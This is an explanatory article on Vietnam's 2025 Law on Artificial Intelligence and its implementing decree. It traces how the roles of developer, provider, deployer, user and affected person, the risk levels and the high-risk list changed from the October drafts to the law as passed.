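# Who must do what under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence: developers, providers, deployers and users

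## OECD and EU terms and Vietnam's drafts, October to December 2025

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (Law No. 134/2025/QH15) is the country's first stand-alone statute on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology drafted it, the National Assembly (Quốc hội) passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), covers the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems in Vietnam by Vietnamese and foreign parties. It excludes work that serves only defence, security or government cipher services. Its duties depend on a party's role, so a company that trains a model has different duties from the company that sells a product built on it or the hospital that buys the product.

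The law replaced AI rules that had hardly begun to apply. In June 2025 the Assembly passed a Law on Digital Technology Industry, which contained some first provisions on AI and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Vietnam's draft AI law*, an article by the law firm Baker McKenzie, this made Vietnam one of the first countries in the region with specific AI provisions. Article 33 of the new law repeals the earlier law's whole AI chapter and four provisions elsewhere in it.

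A party's duties depend largely on the system's risk level. Article 9 sets three levels. A high-risk system is one that may cause significant harm to life, health, the lawful rights and interests of people or organisations, the national or public interest, or national security. A medium-risk system is one that may confuse, influence or manipulate its users because they do not realise they are dealing with an AI system or content it generated. All other systems are low-risk. The criteria for classifying a system are its impact on human rights, safety and security, its field of use, and how many people it reaches.

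The name of the middle level is a little misleading, since the level does not cover moderate harm in general. It does cover a chatbot that callers could mistake for a human clerk. A scheduling program that occasionally wastes a factory's electricity also does some harm, but nobody mistakes it for a person, so it would be low-risk unless the harm became significant.

### The borrowed vocabulary

The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, traces many of the law's concepts to the European Union's AI Act. Both draw on a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies. The 2023 revision of the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Those outputs (predictions,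 content, recommendations, decisions) can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

The OECD uses one broad term, "AI actors", for everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. That is enough for a statement of principles, but it would not help an inspector determine which of four companies should have kept the technical file.

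The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides the actors up. In its 2024 text the definition of an AI system follows the OECD's almost word for word, and these are the main roles:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.
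- An importer, located in the EU, places on the EU market a system that bears the name or trademark of someone established outside it.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available on that market.

The 2024 text defines neither a "developer" nor a "user". Vietnam's drafters wanted both roles, and much of their rewriting in the autumn of 2025 came from fitting them, and later a broader idea of the affected person, into a European framework.

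### Four days in October

The ministry opened its draft to public comment until 20 October 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025), the law was then due to take effect on 1 January 2026, with the high-risk duties following 18 months later. Versions 2.0 and 5.0 of the draft, both titled *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), date from 6 and 10 October. The Ministry of Justice (Bộ Tư pháp) appraisal, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), followed on 18 October, and the Government (Chính phủ) formal submission, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), on 7 November. The last draft before the vote, which went to deputies for approval, circulates in an unofficial English translation as the National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

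| | Version 2.0 | Version 5.0 | Draft for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | Defined | No definition, two mentions | Absent |
| Distributor | Defined | No definition | Absent |
| General-purpose model | Defined | Defined | No definition |
| Non-commercial open-source release | Outside "provider" | Outside "provider" | No exception |
| User | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals and organisations |
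| Roles one body may combine | Developer, provider, importer, distributor | Developer, provider, deployer, user | No rule |
| Risk levels | Four | Four | Three |

Both October drafts adopted the international definition of an AI system with one small change. In the EU text, a system "may" adapt after deployment, but the Vietnamese wording describes every AI system as able to learn from data and adapt after deployment. Read literally, this would exclude a model whose parameters stay fixed once it is installed, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

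On importers, version 2.0 stayed close to the EU. It defined an importer as a person or body based in Vietnam that brings to the Vietnamese market a system under a foreign name or brand. The marked-up copy of that *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* draft (2025) shows a newly added duty in the definition, to check conformity before distribution. Article 13 required the importer, together with the provider, to assess and classify the system before sale, keep the technical file and, for systems that needed a check before sale, submit the dossier. The draft also defined the distributor, but Articles 9 to 24 set it no task of its own.

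By 10 October both definitions had been removed, but version 5.0 still referred to importers. Article 11(1) required "the provider or importer" to classify a system before sale, and Article 24(5) preserved the legal responsibility of importers where Vietnam recognised a foreign assessment. A Vietnamese reseller of a foreign system would have had no definition to help it tell whether it had to classify the system. Article 16(3) required a foreign provider of a high-risk system to set up a legal entity in Vietnam or appoint an agent there. Version 2.0 had already required such providers to have an authorised representative, but version 5.0 no longer defined a local importer as a separate party between the foreign company and the Vietnamese authorities. The drafts contain no explanation for this change.

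The provider's definition in both drafts was the EU's plus an exception: whoever publicly released a system or model as open source, for non-commercial purposes, was not a provider. Version 2.0 spelled out what non-commercial meant in four conditions:

- the release used an internationally recognised open licence;
- it left access to the core components unrestricted;
- it brought in no royalties or direct profit;
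- the publisher kept no control over later use beyond minimal terms on attribution and security.

Version 5.0 kept the exception but deleted the conditions, leaving "non-commercial" with its ordinary meaning. It would have been hard to decide whether the term covered a company that gives away a model to sell the cloud service that runs it.

The exception in the Vietnamese definition was also wider than the EU Act's exemption for free and open-source systems, which doesn't apply if they are high-risk or prohibited, or if the Act's transparency rules cover them. The Vietnamese exception had no such limit, so a high-risk system that a university released free of charge would have had no provider until someone else offered it under their own name.

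The drafters had less difficulty defining the deployer. Both October drafts defined it as an organisation or individual that uses an AI system in its professional activity or in providing services, excluding personal, non-commercial and basic research use. The marked-up copy shows an older version limited to systems within the deployer's own authority, much like the EU wording. The drafters cut that limit in October, then restored it in the draft for approval as systems "within their control". The limit could affect whether a firm counts as a deployer when its staff use an outside chatbot that the firm neither bought nor configured.

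"User" meant an individual who interacts with a system or model, except in testing, development or professional supervision. A company could therefore be a deployer but not a user. An "affected person" was also an individual, one whose life, health, honour, dignity, rights or lawful interests are directly and significantly affected by a system's results. The draft for approval extended both terms to organisations and included indirect effects in the definition of an affected person.

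One company often builds, sells and uses the same system, so both October drafts had a clause giving a party with several roles all the duties of each. The clause in version 2.0 listed developers, providers, importers and distributors but not deployers, so it only partly covered a bank that built its own credit model and used it on its customers. Version 5.0 corrected this by listing developers, providers, deployers and users. The draft for approval has no such clause, but its definitions don't prevent one party from having several roles.

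### The rules for general-purpose models

The largest block of October text that was later removed dealt with general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many kinds of task and serve as the base for other systems. An early wording in the marked-up copy was close to the EU's, including the reference to training by self-supervision at scale. Version 5.0 used a shorter test, based on whether a model was general and could be built upon, and contained three articles of duties.

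Article 20 required anyone who developed or supplied such a model to assess its risks, publish its capabilities, limits and known dangers, keep a technical file, and give businesses building on the model the documents and tools they needed to comply with the law. They also had to monitor the model, repair faults, and make its output recognisable as AI-generated. Open-source models were exempt from the duties to publish a risk assessment and to supply documents, unless they carried systemic risk.

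Article 21 covered businesses that build on somebody else's model. They could reuse the model maker's documents, but had to verify them and bear final responsibility for the finished system. They could not escape or reduce their own liability by blaming a third party's model. If the finished system was high-risk, its technical file had to include documents on the underlying model and the results of further tests.

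Article 22 placed extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely through the economy or across borders. A model fell into this class if it had high-impact capabilities, if it passed a technical threshold that the Government would set, or if a National Committee on AI designated it. Its provider had to carry out standardised evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), report incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. A provider could argue that its model posed no systemic risk. The authorities could demand repairs, suspend the model or ban it from the Vietnamese market.

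None of this reached the draft for approval, which mentions general-purpose models only among the things the State should fund and build. For a foreign company that trains a large model and sells access to Vietnamese software firms, this was probably the biggest change of the autumn. Version 5.0 would have required the company to give its customers documentation. Without Article 20, the customers must still classify and document their own systems, but they have to obtain what they need from the model maker by contract. The model maker is still a "developer", but developers have duties mainly after something has gone wrong.

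### Explanations and shared duties

Article 12(4) of Version 5.0 also gave people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to ask for a reasonable explanation of how the decision was made, including the sources of the input data, the processing method and the basis for the result. The answer had to come within a reasonable time and could not reveal state secrets, trade secrets or personal data. The article made the provider and deployer accountable for the system's accuracy, transparency and safety, but did not specify which of them had to answer the request. The EU Act has a comparable right and requires the deployer to give the explanation.

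Support for a right to an explanation seemed to be weakening as early as October. Version 2.0 listed the right among the law's basic principles, in Article 4(3), and again in its transparency article. Four days later, only the transparency article still mentioned it. The draft for approval dropped the right and instead required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to give users and affected persons public information about what the system does, how it operates and what its risks are. A rejected loan applicant, for example, could learn in general terms how the bank's scoring system works, but would have no right under this law to learn why it scored them as it did.

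Article 16 of version 5.0 had a different weakness, because it addressed "provider and deployer" together and gave them a single list of nine duties for high-risk systems. The duties included risk management over the whole lifecycle, control of the origin, quality and representativeness of training data, technical files and logs, human oversight, cybersecurity, registration on the national AI portal and monitoring after sale. Some of these suit either party, but a district hospital that buys a diagnostic program has no access to the images that trained it. Article 16, on its face, still made the hospital responsible for their representativeness. The article also did not specify whether compliance by one party relieved the other of its duties.

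The draft for approval separated the provider's duties from the deployer's. The provider governs the data and designs the system so that people can intervene, while the deployer runs it within its intended purpose and keeps intervention possible in practice. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reports that when the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the bill on 21 November, the parliamentary Committee for Science, Technology and Environment had asked for clearer accountability between the parties. Its main concerns were foreign providers of cross-border services, and the difference between deliberate violations, negligence and unforeseeable technical failures. This request could plausibly explain the separate lists, though it was broader than a redrafting of Article 16.

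### From four risk levels to three

Both October drafts had a fourth level above high risk, "unacceptable". In version 2.0 it covered systems that could do grave and irreparable damage to national security, social order, ethics, culture or human rights, and systems that carried out or assisted acts banned by law. Version 5.0 dropped ethics and culture from that definition. Its Article 14 named six cases:

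- deliberate manipulation that robs people of their autonomy and harms them;
- social credit scoring that leads to unfair treatment in unrelated settings;
- exploitation of people made vulnerable by age, disability or circumstances;
- large facial-recognition databases built by unlawful scraping of images;
- fake content that seriously endangers public order or national security;
- systems developed or used to oppose the Vietnamese State.

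According to the marked-up copy, an earlier wording classed as medium-risk every system that was not high-risk, interacted directly with people and generated or edited content. The drafters had already replaced this with a test of whether users might be misled, which frees many ordinary tools from the medium-risk rules. Providers remained responsible for classification throughout. In *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, Trần (2025), the director of the legal website LuatVietnam.vn, welcomed this as one of the draft's notable points.

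VietNamNet reported that the bill still had four risk levels on 21 November. The draft for approval has three, and a list of prohibited acts in Article 7 replaces the fourth, top level. Anh Huy reports in *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections* that the committee wanted the law to list prohibited acts so that violations could be identified early, from research through to use. That was not a request to remove the top risk level. The committee also proposed a ban on manipulating votes and elections, which Article 7 does not explicitly mention.

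The October drafts banned a class of AI systems, so a provider could in principle have to classify its own system as unacceptable and keep it off the market. The law now has three risk classifications, none of which makes a system unlawful, and it separately prohibits certain conduct. Article 7 applies to anyone who develops, provides, deploys or uses AI for a forbidden purpose. It also covers acts that never depended on a system's risk level, such as disabling human oversight or removing mandatory labels.

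Article 7 keeps the bans on deceptive manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups and dangerous fake content, but it no longer names social scoring or scraped facial databases, both of which the EU Act expressly prohibits. The general ban on unlawful data collection remains and should cover much of the scraping, but no remaining ban covers social scoring as closely.

### The draft put to the vote

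VNA's *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025) reports that the Assembly was due to discuss the bill on 27 November. VietnamPlus' *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development* reports that one deputy, Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga of Quang Tri province, wanted the bill's scope defined more clearly to avoid overlap with the legislation on science, technology and innovation. The scope had widened since October. Both early drafts exempted systems that served only scientific research and, within limits, in-house development and testing, but the draft for approval exempts neither.

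Its English translation lists "critical infrastructure" among the exempt purposes, which would exempt power grids and hospital networks from the law. The Vietnamese term in the law that the National Assembly passed is *cơ yếu*, which means government cipher work and is far narrower. The translation also calls the deployer an "implementer" or "implementing party", and sometimes calls the provider a "supplier".

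Its definition of the deployer lists organisations, individuals and state agencies. Neither October draft mentioned agencies in that definition. Vietnamese statutes often list agencies and organisations separately, as Article 2 of this draft does, so the addition made clear that a ministry or provincial office running an AI system had a deployer's duties. The definition the Assembly adopted on 10 December lists only organisations and individuals.

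## The definitions in the law as passed

State agencies probably still have a deployer's duties, even though they were dropped from the definition of a deployer. Article 2 of the text that the Quốc hội passed still applies the law to Vietnamese agencies, organisations and individuals (*cơ quan, tổ chức, cá nhân*). If "organisation" in Article 3 did not include agencies, a ministry would be subject to the law but could never hold any of its roles. English readers may miss this difference between the two articles, because the Vietnam Government Portal's translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), omits "agencies" from Article 2. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the portal marks the translation "For reference only".

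### Scope

Article 1 has one exclusion, for defence, security and cipher work, and the word *chỉ* ("only") limits it to activity that serves no other purpose. It would not cover the whole of a camera network that the police use for security and the city uses to time its traffic lights. Version 5.0 of the draft, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), had a clause that kept the civilian functions of such mixed systems within the law once they reached the market, but the final law has no such clause. Because the final law excludes activities rather than systems, the police could still argue that their own use of the cameras is a separate, exempt activity.

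The final law also omits the October drafts' exemptions for scientific research and in-house testing, both of which have counterparts in the EU Act. This makes little practical difference to a university laboratory that trains a model and never releases it, since most duties fall on providers and deployers. The laboratory must still follow the rules on lawful data collection and research ethics, and it shares the general duty to keep its systems safe.

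The test for foreigners is narrower in the law as passed than in the October text, which covered any activity that affected people, organisations or systems in Vietnam. The law applies to foreign organisations and individuals who "take part in AI activities in Vietnam" (*tham gia vào hoạt động trí tuệ nhân tạo tại Việt Nam*). A foreign company that sells subscriptions to Vietnamese hospitals clearly does. A laboratory that trains a model abroad, publishes it online and deals with no one in Vietnam probably does not, even if Vietnamese firms build products on the model.

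The EU Act reaches further in this respect because it can apply to a foreign provider or deployer when someone uses the system's output in the EU, whereas Vietnam's law has no test based on output. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which examines how organisations in four African countries can prepare for the Act, therefore looks for a connection between the EU and either the system or its output.

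### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines artificial intelligence as the performance by electronic means of human intellectual capacities, "including" learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding natural language. Version 5.0 also defined "AI technology", listing methods such as deep learning and large language models. The final law lists no methods, so a system is not excluded merely because its makers used an unusual technique.

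Article 3(2) builds the definition of an AI system on Article 3(1). Most of its elements come from the OECD and the EU, with some differences in wording:

| Element | OECD, 2023 | EU Act, 2024 | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capacities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | System performs "AI capacities" |
| Autonomy | Varies between systems | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Adaptation after deployment | Varies between systems | System "may" adapt | System is able to adapt by itself |
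| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Clearly specified or implicitly formed |
| Inference | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers from input data to generate outputs |
| What outputs can influence | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or digital environments |

The reference to human capacities probably doesn't exclude a program that forecasts river levels from thousands of sensors, even if no human mind could do the same. The list in Article 3(1) is open-ended, and "reasoning" is a broad word.

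The Vietnamese text uses the verb *hình thành*, "to form", for objectives, which leaves room for aims that emerge during training. The Viet Nam News translation of the National Assembly's text uses "explicitly or implicitly set objectives", which suggests that somebody chose them. The OECD's explanatory memorandum traces even implicit objectives to a human who began the development, but it accepts that some systems develop their own sub-objectives.

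The missing "how" in the inference element may matter more. A system that infers how to produce its outputs works out at least part of the method. Without "how", the definition seems closer to covering a tax calculator that applies rules typed in by a programmer, since the calculator also turns input data into a result. Such a program is then excluded mainly by the wording on adaptation, which has its own problems.

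### Adaptation after deployment

The Vietnamese phrase is *có khả năng tự thích nghi sau khi được triển khai*, literally "having the ability to adapt by itself after deployment". The English translations differ. The Vietnam Government Portal has "have self-adaptation ability", and Vietnam Law Magazine, which prints the Vietnamese and English definitions side by side, has "capable of self-adaptation". LuatVietnam's translation of the National Assembly text uses the EU's wording, "may exhibit adaptiveness".

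LuatVietnam's choice has some merit. *Có khả năng* can also mean "likely to", as it does in Article 11, on content likely to confuse people. But a few words later in Article 3(2), the drafters used *có thể*, the more usual word for "can" or "may", for outputs that can influence an environment. They could have used it for adaptation too. "Capable of" is the more faithful translation, and it makes adaptation look like a requirement.

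Read literally, this wording, like the October wording, would exclude a model with fixed parameters unless something else in the system adapts. A chatbot with fixed parameters might still qualify if it remembers a customer's earlier questions and adjusts its answers. A program that reads every chest X-ray the same way until its maker installs an update would not qualify, because an engineer's update is not adaptation by the system itself.

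Excluding fixed models would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. Article 6 calls for stricter risk management in healthcare, where a fixed model is often the safer choice because its performance doesn't drift after testing. If freezing a model were enough to exempt it, a manufacturer could avoid the rules on high-risk systems by turning off a feature it may not want.

No Vietnamese authority appears to have settled the point. Baker McKenzie (2026) says the law has "many discrepancies and vague issues" that await clarification from the Government. Rajah & Tann Asia reads the definitions as broad enough to cover machine learning models, generative AI and automated decision-making tools, but does not address frozen models.

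Foreign guidance also suggests that an AI system need not adapt. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU definition treat adaptiveness as not decisive, according to the law firm Linklaters, and the OECD writes that "some" systems can adapt. Neither source binds a Vietnamese court, but the Vietnamese definition clearly derives from theirs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's. A Vietnamese court or ministry will probably treat adaptation as optional, and a provider would be taking a large risk by assuming otherwise.

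### Developers and providers

Article 3(3) defines a developer as a party that designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model, algorithm or system. The party must also have direct control over the technical methods, the training data or the model's parameters.

The control test excludes an outside laboratory that only measures a finished product's error rate, because testing gives it no control over any of the three. It probably also excludes workers who label images to a client's specification. But control over one of the three is enough. A company that uses its own records to fine-tune a model through a cloud service is a developer because it controls the training data, even if it never sees the parameters.

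The adopted definition of a developer names fine-tuning and doesn't require the change to be material, so even light fine-tuning can make someone a developer if the control test is met. Vietnam Investment Review's *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law* describes a developer as including anyone who "materially modifies" a system, but that phrase isn't in the adopted definition.

The developer is the only one of the five parties whose definition mentions models. A provider supplies an AI system, so a laboratory that only licenses a bare model to other companies is a developer but not a provider. Article 6 of Decree 142, which Nam Dương reproduces in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, likewise limits risk classification to systems and covers a model only as a component of one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* treats the boundary between the two as an unresolved problem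 in AI regulation generally. A chat application is a system, but it is less clear whether a model becomes one when its maker hosts it, adds safety filters and sells access to programmers.

Under Article 3(4), whoever puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, brand or trademark is the provider, whether it built the system or bought it from someone else. The EU's definition also requires the provider to have developed the system or had it developed. A Vietnamese company that buys a finished foreign product and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider by definition, whereas the EU covers such a company through a separate rule in Article 25.

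A reseller that sells a foreign AI system under the maker's name does not clearly fit any role defined in Vietnam's law. The maker is the provider, and the reseller becomes a deployer or user only if it uses the system itself. Under the EU AI Act, the same reseller would be an importer or distributor and would have to do its own checks before selling the system.

Article 3(4) doesn't mention price, and the October exception for non-commercial open-source releases is gone. A university that publishes a finished diagnostic tool for free under its own name therefore appears to be a provider. If it publishes only the model, it is a developer.

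The law also does not define "put into use". The equivalent EU term, "putting into service", expressly includes supply for a provider's own use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it can cover systems that never leave the company. By the same reasoning, a Vietnamese bank that builds a fraud detector for its own staff is probably both provider and deployer, though it could object that it is not a provider because an internal tool carries no name. The distinction may have little practical effect, because Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) lists internal-use systems among those that Decree 142 may leave outside the high-risk and medium-risk rules.

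### Deployers, users and affected persons

A deployer uses a system "within its control" in professional, commercial or service activity. Article 3(5) excludes use for "personal, non-commercial purposes". A self-employed translator who uses a chatbot for paid work is a deployer, but someone who asks one about a rash at home is not.

A volunteer clinic is harder to classify because its work is non-commercial but not personal. The Vietnamese text has only a comma between the two words, so the exclusion could require both conditions or just one. Vietnam Law Magazine translates the phrase as "personal and non-commercial", which would make the clinic a deployer. That reading seems right because the clinic provides a service. The EU definition, which *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reproduces, excludes only "personal non-professional activity" and would probably also make the clinic a deployer.

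Article 3(6) defines a user broadly, as anyone, including a company, who interacts directly with an AI system or uses its outputs. "Directly" applies only to the interaction, so a person who uses the outputs without interacting directly with the system is still a user.

The definition of a user therefore overlaps with that of a deployer. Suppose a furniture shop offers credit. If it buys credit scores from a finance company that runs the AI, it is only a user, because it uses the outputs but doesn't control the system. If it licenses the scoring software and runs it, it is both a deployer and a user. If it uploads applicants' details to the finance company's website and adjusts the cut-off score there, whether it is also a deployer depends on how much control Article 3(5) requires, which the law doesn't specify.

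Whether the shop is a user or a deployer matters because deployers have many more duties. Users of high-risk systems must follow the operating instructions, not interfere with the system's functions, and report incidents to the deployer. A contract that calls the shop a "user" would not settle which it is. Tilleke & Gibbins' *A Closer Look at Vietnam's New AI Law* (2026) warns of unexpected exposure where contractual roles differ from legal ones, and adds that an organisation can hold several roles within one system.

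The EU Act avoids this overlap because it gives no separate duties to "users". The shop is a deployer if it uses the system under its authority, and otherwise it normally has no role. The Vietnamese approach covers more people, some of whom can do little to carry out their duties. For example, an insurer that pays claims based on AI-written medical reports uses outputs, but it may never have seen the operating instructions.

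Affected persons have no duties in that capacity. Article 3(7) defines them as any person or organisation whose rights, lawful interests, life, health, property, reputation or opportunity to access services is directly or indirectly affected by a system's deployment or outputs. Some English versions shorten the last item to "access to services". The Vietnamese *cơ hội tiếp cận* means the *opportunity* for access, which would more clearly include a person who never learns of a loan because the bank's software excluded them from the offer. The law drops the October draft's requirement that the effect be significant. The EU Act also uses the term "affected persons", but doesn't define it.

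### A medical-image reader and its five parties

Suppose a foreign laboratory trains a general image model. A Vietnamese company uses the model to build a program that looks for tumours in scans, and sells it under its own brand. A hospital runs the program, a doctor reads the result and a patient receives treatment.

| Party | Hospital runs the product as sold | Hospital fine-tunes the model | Hospital rebrands the product |
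|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laboratory | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Vietnamese company | Provider and developer | Provider and developer | Developer; perhaps still provider |
| Hospital | Deployer and user | Deployer, user and developer | Deployer, user and provider |
| Doctor | User | User | User |
| Patient | Affected person | Affected person | Affected person |

The laboratory fits the definition of a developer, but the law binds it only if it takes part in AI activities in Vietnam. Selling the company access to the model would probably be enough, while publishing the model online for anyone to download might not be. The EU Act would treat the laboratory as the provider of a general-purpose model. In Vietnam the company has to obtain the information it needs by contract, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* warns that a policy alone can't prove an organisation's compliance if somebody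 else controls the model, the data and the technical documents.

The company is also a developer, because it designed the program around the model and controls how that program works. The doctor uses the system professionally but is not a deployer, because the hospital controls it. A doctor who subscribed to the same product for a private clinic would be both deployer and user. The patient is an affected person from the start and, oddly, could also become a user by taking the AI-written report to another hospital for a second opinion, because the definition of a user includes someone who "uses the outputs".

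Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own scans. It becomes a developer because it trains part of the model and controls the training data. The company remains the provider because the product still carries its brand, even though it may no longer be able to predict how the system behaves. If the change creates new or higher risks, the hospital must work with the company to reclassify the system.

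*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under Article 25 of the EU Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system replaces the original provider and takes over its responsibilities. The rule applies to high-risk systems, and a small adjustment would not count as substantial. Vietnam's law has no equivalent rule. Fine-tuning gives the hospital an additional role without removing any of the company's, so the company has a strong reason to forbid it in the contract of sale.

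If the hospital instead leaves the model alone but puts the program into use under its own name, it becomes a provider under Article 3(4), regardless of who developed the system. Changing only the name therefore gives the hospital heavier duties than fine-tuning does, although fine-tuning is much more likely to change a diagnosis.

The company remains the provider of the copies it sells elsewhere under its own brand. The hospital's copy may now have two providers, because the company put the product on the market under its own name before the hospital renamed it. The EU Act expressly addresses this for high-risk systems. Whoever puts its name on one already on the market becomes its provider in place of the original one, which must normally still cooperate and supply information. Vietnam's law also leaves open how much rebranding is enough. A hospital logo on the login page, above "powered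 by" and the company's name, could be read either way.

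## Duties before and during use

The company that sells the medical-image reader under its own brand is the provider. Its first duty, under Article 10 of the law, is to rate the system as high, medium or low risk before it goes into use. The hospital, as deployer, inherits that rating. No official approves the rating in advance, but Article 6 of Decree 142, the Government's implementing decree, makes the provider legally responsible for the rating's accuracy and truthfulness, as Nam Dương reports.

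A provider that can't determine its system's risk level may ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance based on its technical file. The ministry will also supply an electronic tool for self-classification. According to index.vn, the tool is advisory and adds no approval step.

### The 46 high-risk systems

The law defines a high-risk system by the harm it may cause, and a provider could argue at length about whether a given harm is "significant". Decree 142 removes most of that argument by making a system high-risk only if it is on a list that the Prime Minister issues. The list is Decision 33, dated 30 June 2026 and in force since 15 August. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that systems outside it escape the high-risk duties. Another law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems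 across six sectors* (2026), counts the entries by sector:

| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Highly autonomous driving, road and rail signals, air traffic management |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Ranking applications for ethnic policies, deciding registrations without official review |
| Education | 3 | Automatic exams and ranking, monitoring of learners, self-study content from uncontrolled sources |
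| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots and other machines that treat patients automatically |
| Banking | 2 | High-value transactions and credit decisions without human approval |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

A system in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it matches the description of an entry on the list, and many descriptions cover only systems whose output decides a matter without meaningful human review. For example, a program that scores credit applicants and pays out loans by itself is on the list, but it isn't if a credit officer independently approves each loan.

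The rating therefore depends partly on how the bank organises its work, which the software company may not know when it rates the system. An officer who approves several hundred recommendations a day without opening a file is also hardly giving independent approval, but the bank could still show a human signature on every loan.

Employment is not among the six sectors, so a general program for screening job applicants is not high-risk in Vietnam. The EU Act classifies such programs as high-risk.

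### Where the medical-image reader falls

The image reader is not on the list either. Both health entries cover machines that act on the patient's body. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe them as AI in surgical robots or other automated machinery that directly performs treatment, without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings. *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (VGP, 2026), from the Government's news service, refers more loosely to equipment "automatically controlled using AI". Even that wording does not cover a program that marks a possible tumour and leaves the rest to a doctor, because the program does not control any equipment.

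This result is surprising because a missed tumour can kill someone, which is plainly significant harm under Article 9 of the law. A provider that follows the list still has a strong answer to the objection that a decree can't narrow a statute, because the law itself leaves the details of classification to the Government and the list to the Prime Minister. Under the 2024 text of the EU Act, the same software would normally be high-risk, since diagnostic software is a medical device and usually needs an outside check.

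The reader also does not seem to be medium-risk, since the doctor knows exactly what produced the result. Decree 142 also has exclusions, which the law firm Viet An Law sets out in Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. They include systems that only support technical editing and systems that supply no service or content to the public, directly or through a third party. The reader is probably low-risk, at least until the company adds a feature that writes to patients in the doctor's name.

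A low risk rating doesn't exempt an AI system from other legislation. As Viet An Law points out, a product containing AI must still meet the standards for its product type. Article 6 of the AI law also requires ministries to set safety requirements for AI in their own fields, so the Ministry of Health could impose stricter conditions on diagnostic software without a change to Decision 33.

### The dossier and the portal

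If a system is medium-risk or high-risk, its provider must support the rating with a classification dossier. Tilleke & Gibbins list the main contents:

- the system and its intended purpose;
- the setting in which people will use it and whom it will affect;
- the principal input data;
- the measures for managing risk.

The provider generally does not have to hand over source code, model parameters, raw training data or protected confidential information. Documentation that follows equivalent international standards is acceptable, so a foreign company should not have to rewrite its files for Vietnam.

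Where a system uses personal data, the impact assessment that data-protection legislation requires may replace the classification dossier or form part of it. Replacing the dossier makes sense for the lending program, because much of the danger lies in how it handles applicants' records. A self-driving bus may also process passengers' faces, but an assessment of how it stores them would reveal little about whether the bus brakes in time. Its provider would be wiser to include the data assessment in a full dossier than to file it alone.

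The provider then notifies the ministry of the rating through the national AI portal before the system goes into use. It can fill in an online form or send the information automatically from its own software. The portal issues an identification code and an electronic confirmation without anyone first examining the notice, so the code proves only that the provider filed one.

The law required these notices for nearly six months before there was a portal to receive them. Decree 142 contained transitional provisions for this period, but in June Tilleke & Gibbins noted that no formal alternative for submissions had been announced. The ministry opened the portal on 28 August 2026, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) in the Government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The portal also publishes assessment results and the outcome of violation cases. Viet An Law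 adds that systems for the internal operations of Party, political, defence and security agencies are exempt from publication there.

The provider must review a system's risk rating after a significant change that alters the risk, after a serious incident that reveals a higher risk, or when new rules or the authorities require it. A deployer that makes a system riskier by fine-tuning it, integrating it, or changing its function or purpose must help reclassify it. For example, a bank that stops having officers approve its loans would have this duty.

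Viet An Law warns start-ups that integrating an outside model, such as one from OpenAI, can trigger reclassification. Many of these start-ups must first classify the system themselves, because selling the finished product under their own name makes them the provider of a new system.

### Conformity assessment

A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements of Article 14 of the law. The provider may not put the system into service without an assessment result. A registered or recognised outside body must assess some systems. For the others, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire such a body, and remains responsible for the result either way.

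Decision 33 sets the route separately for each entry in the appendix, so a provider has to look up its own system there. Neither Tilleke & Gibbins nor Rahmat Lim & Partners lists the entries that need outside certification. Providers may also have trouble finding a certifier. In May 2026, the law firm VCI Legal wrote in *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* that it was unclear which organisations were officially licensed to certify systems.

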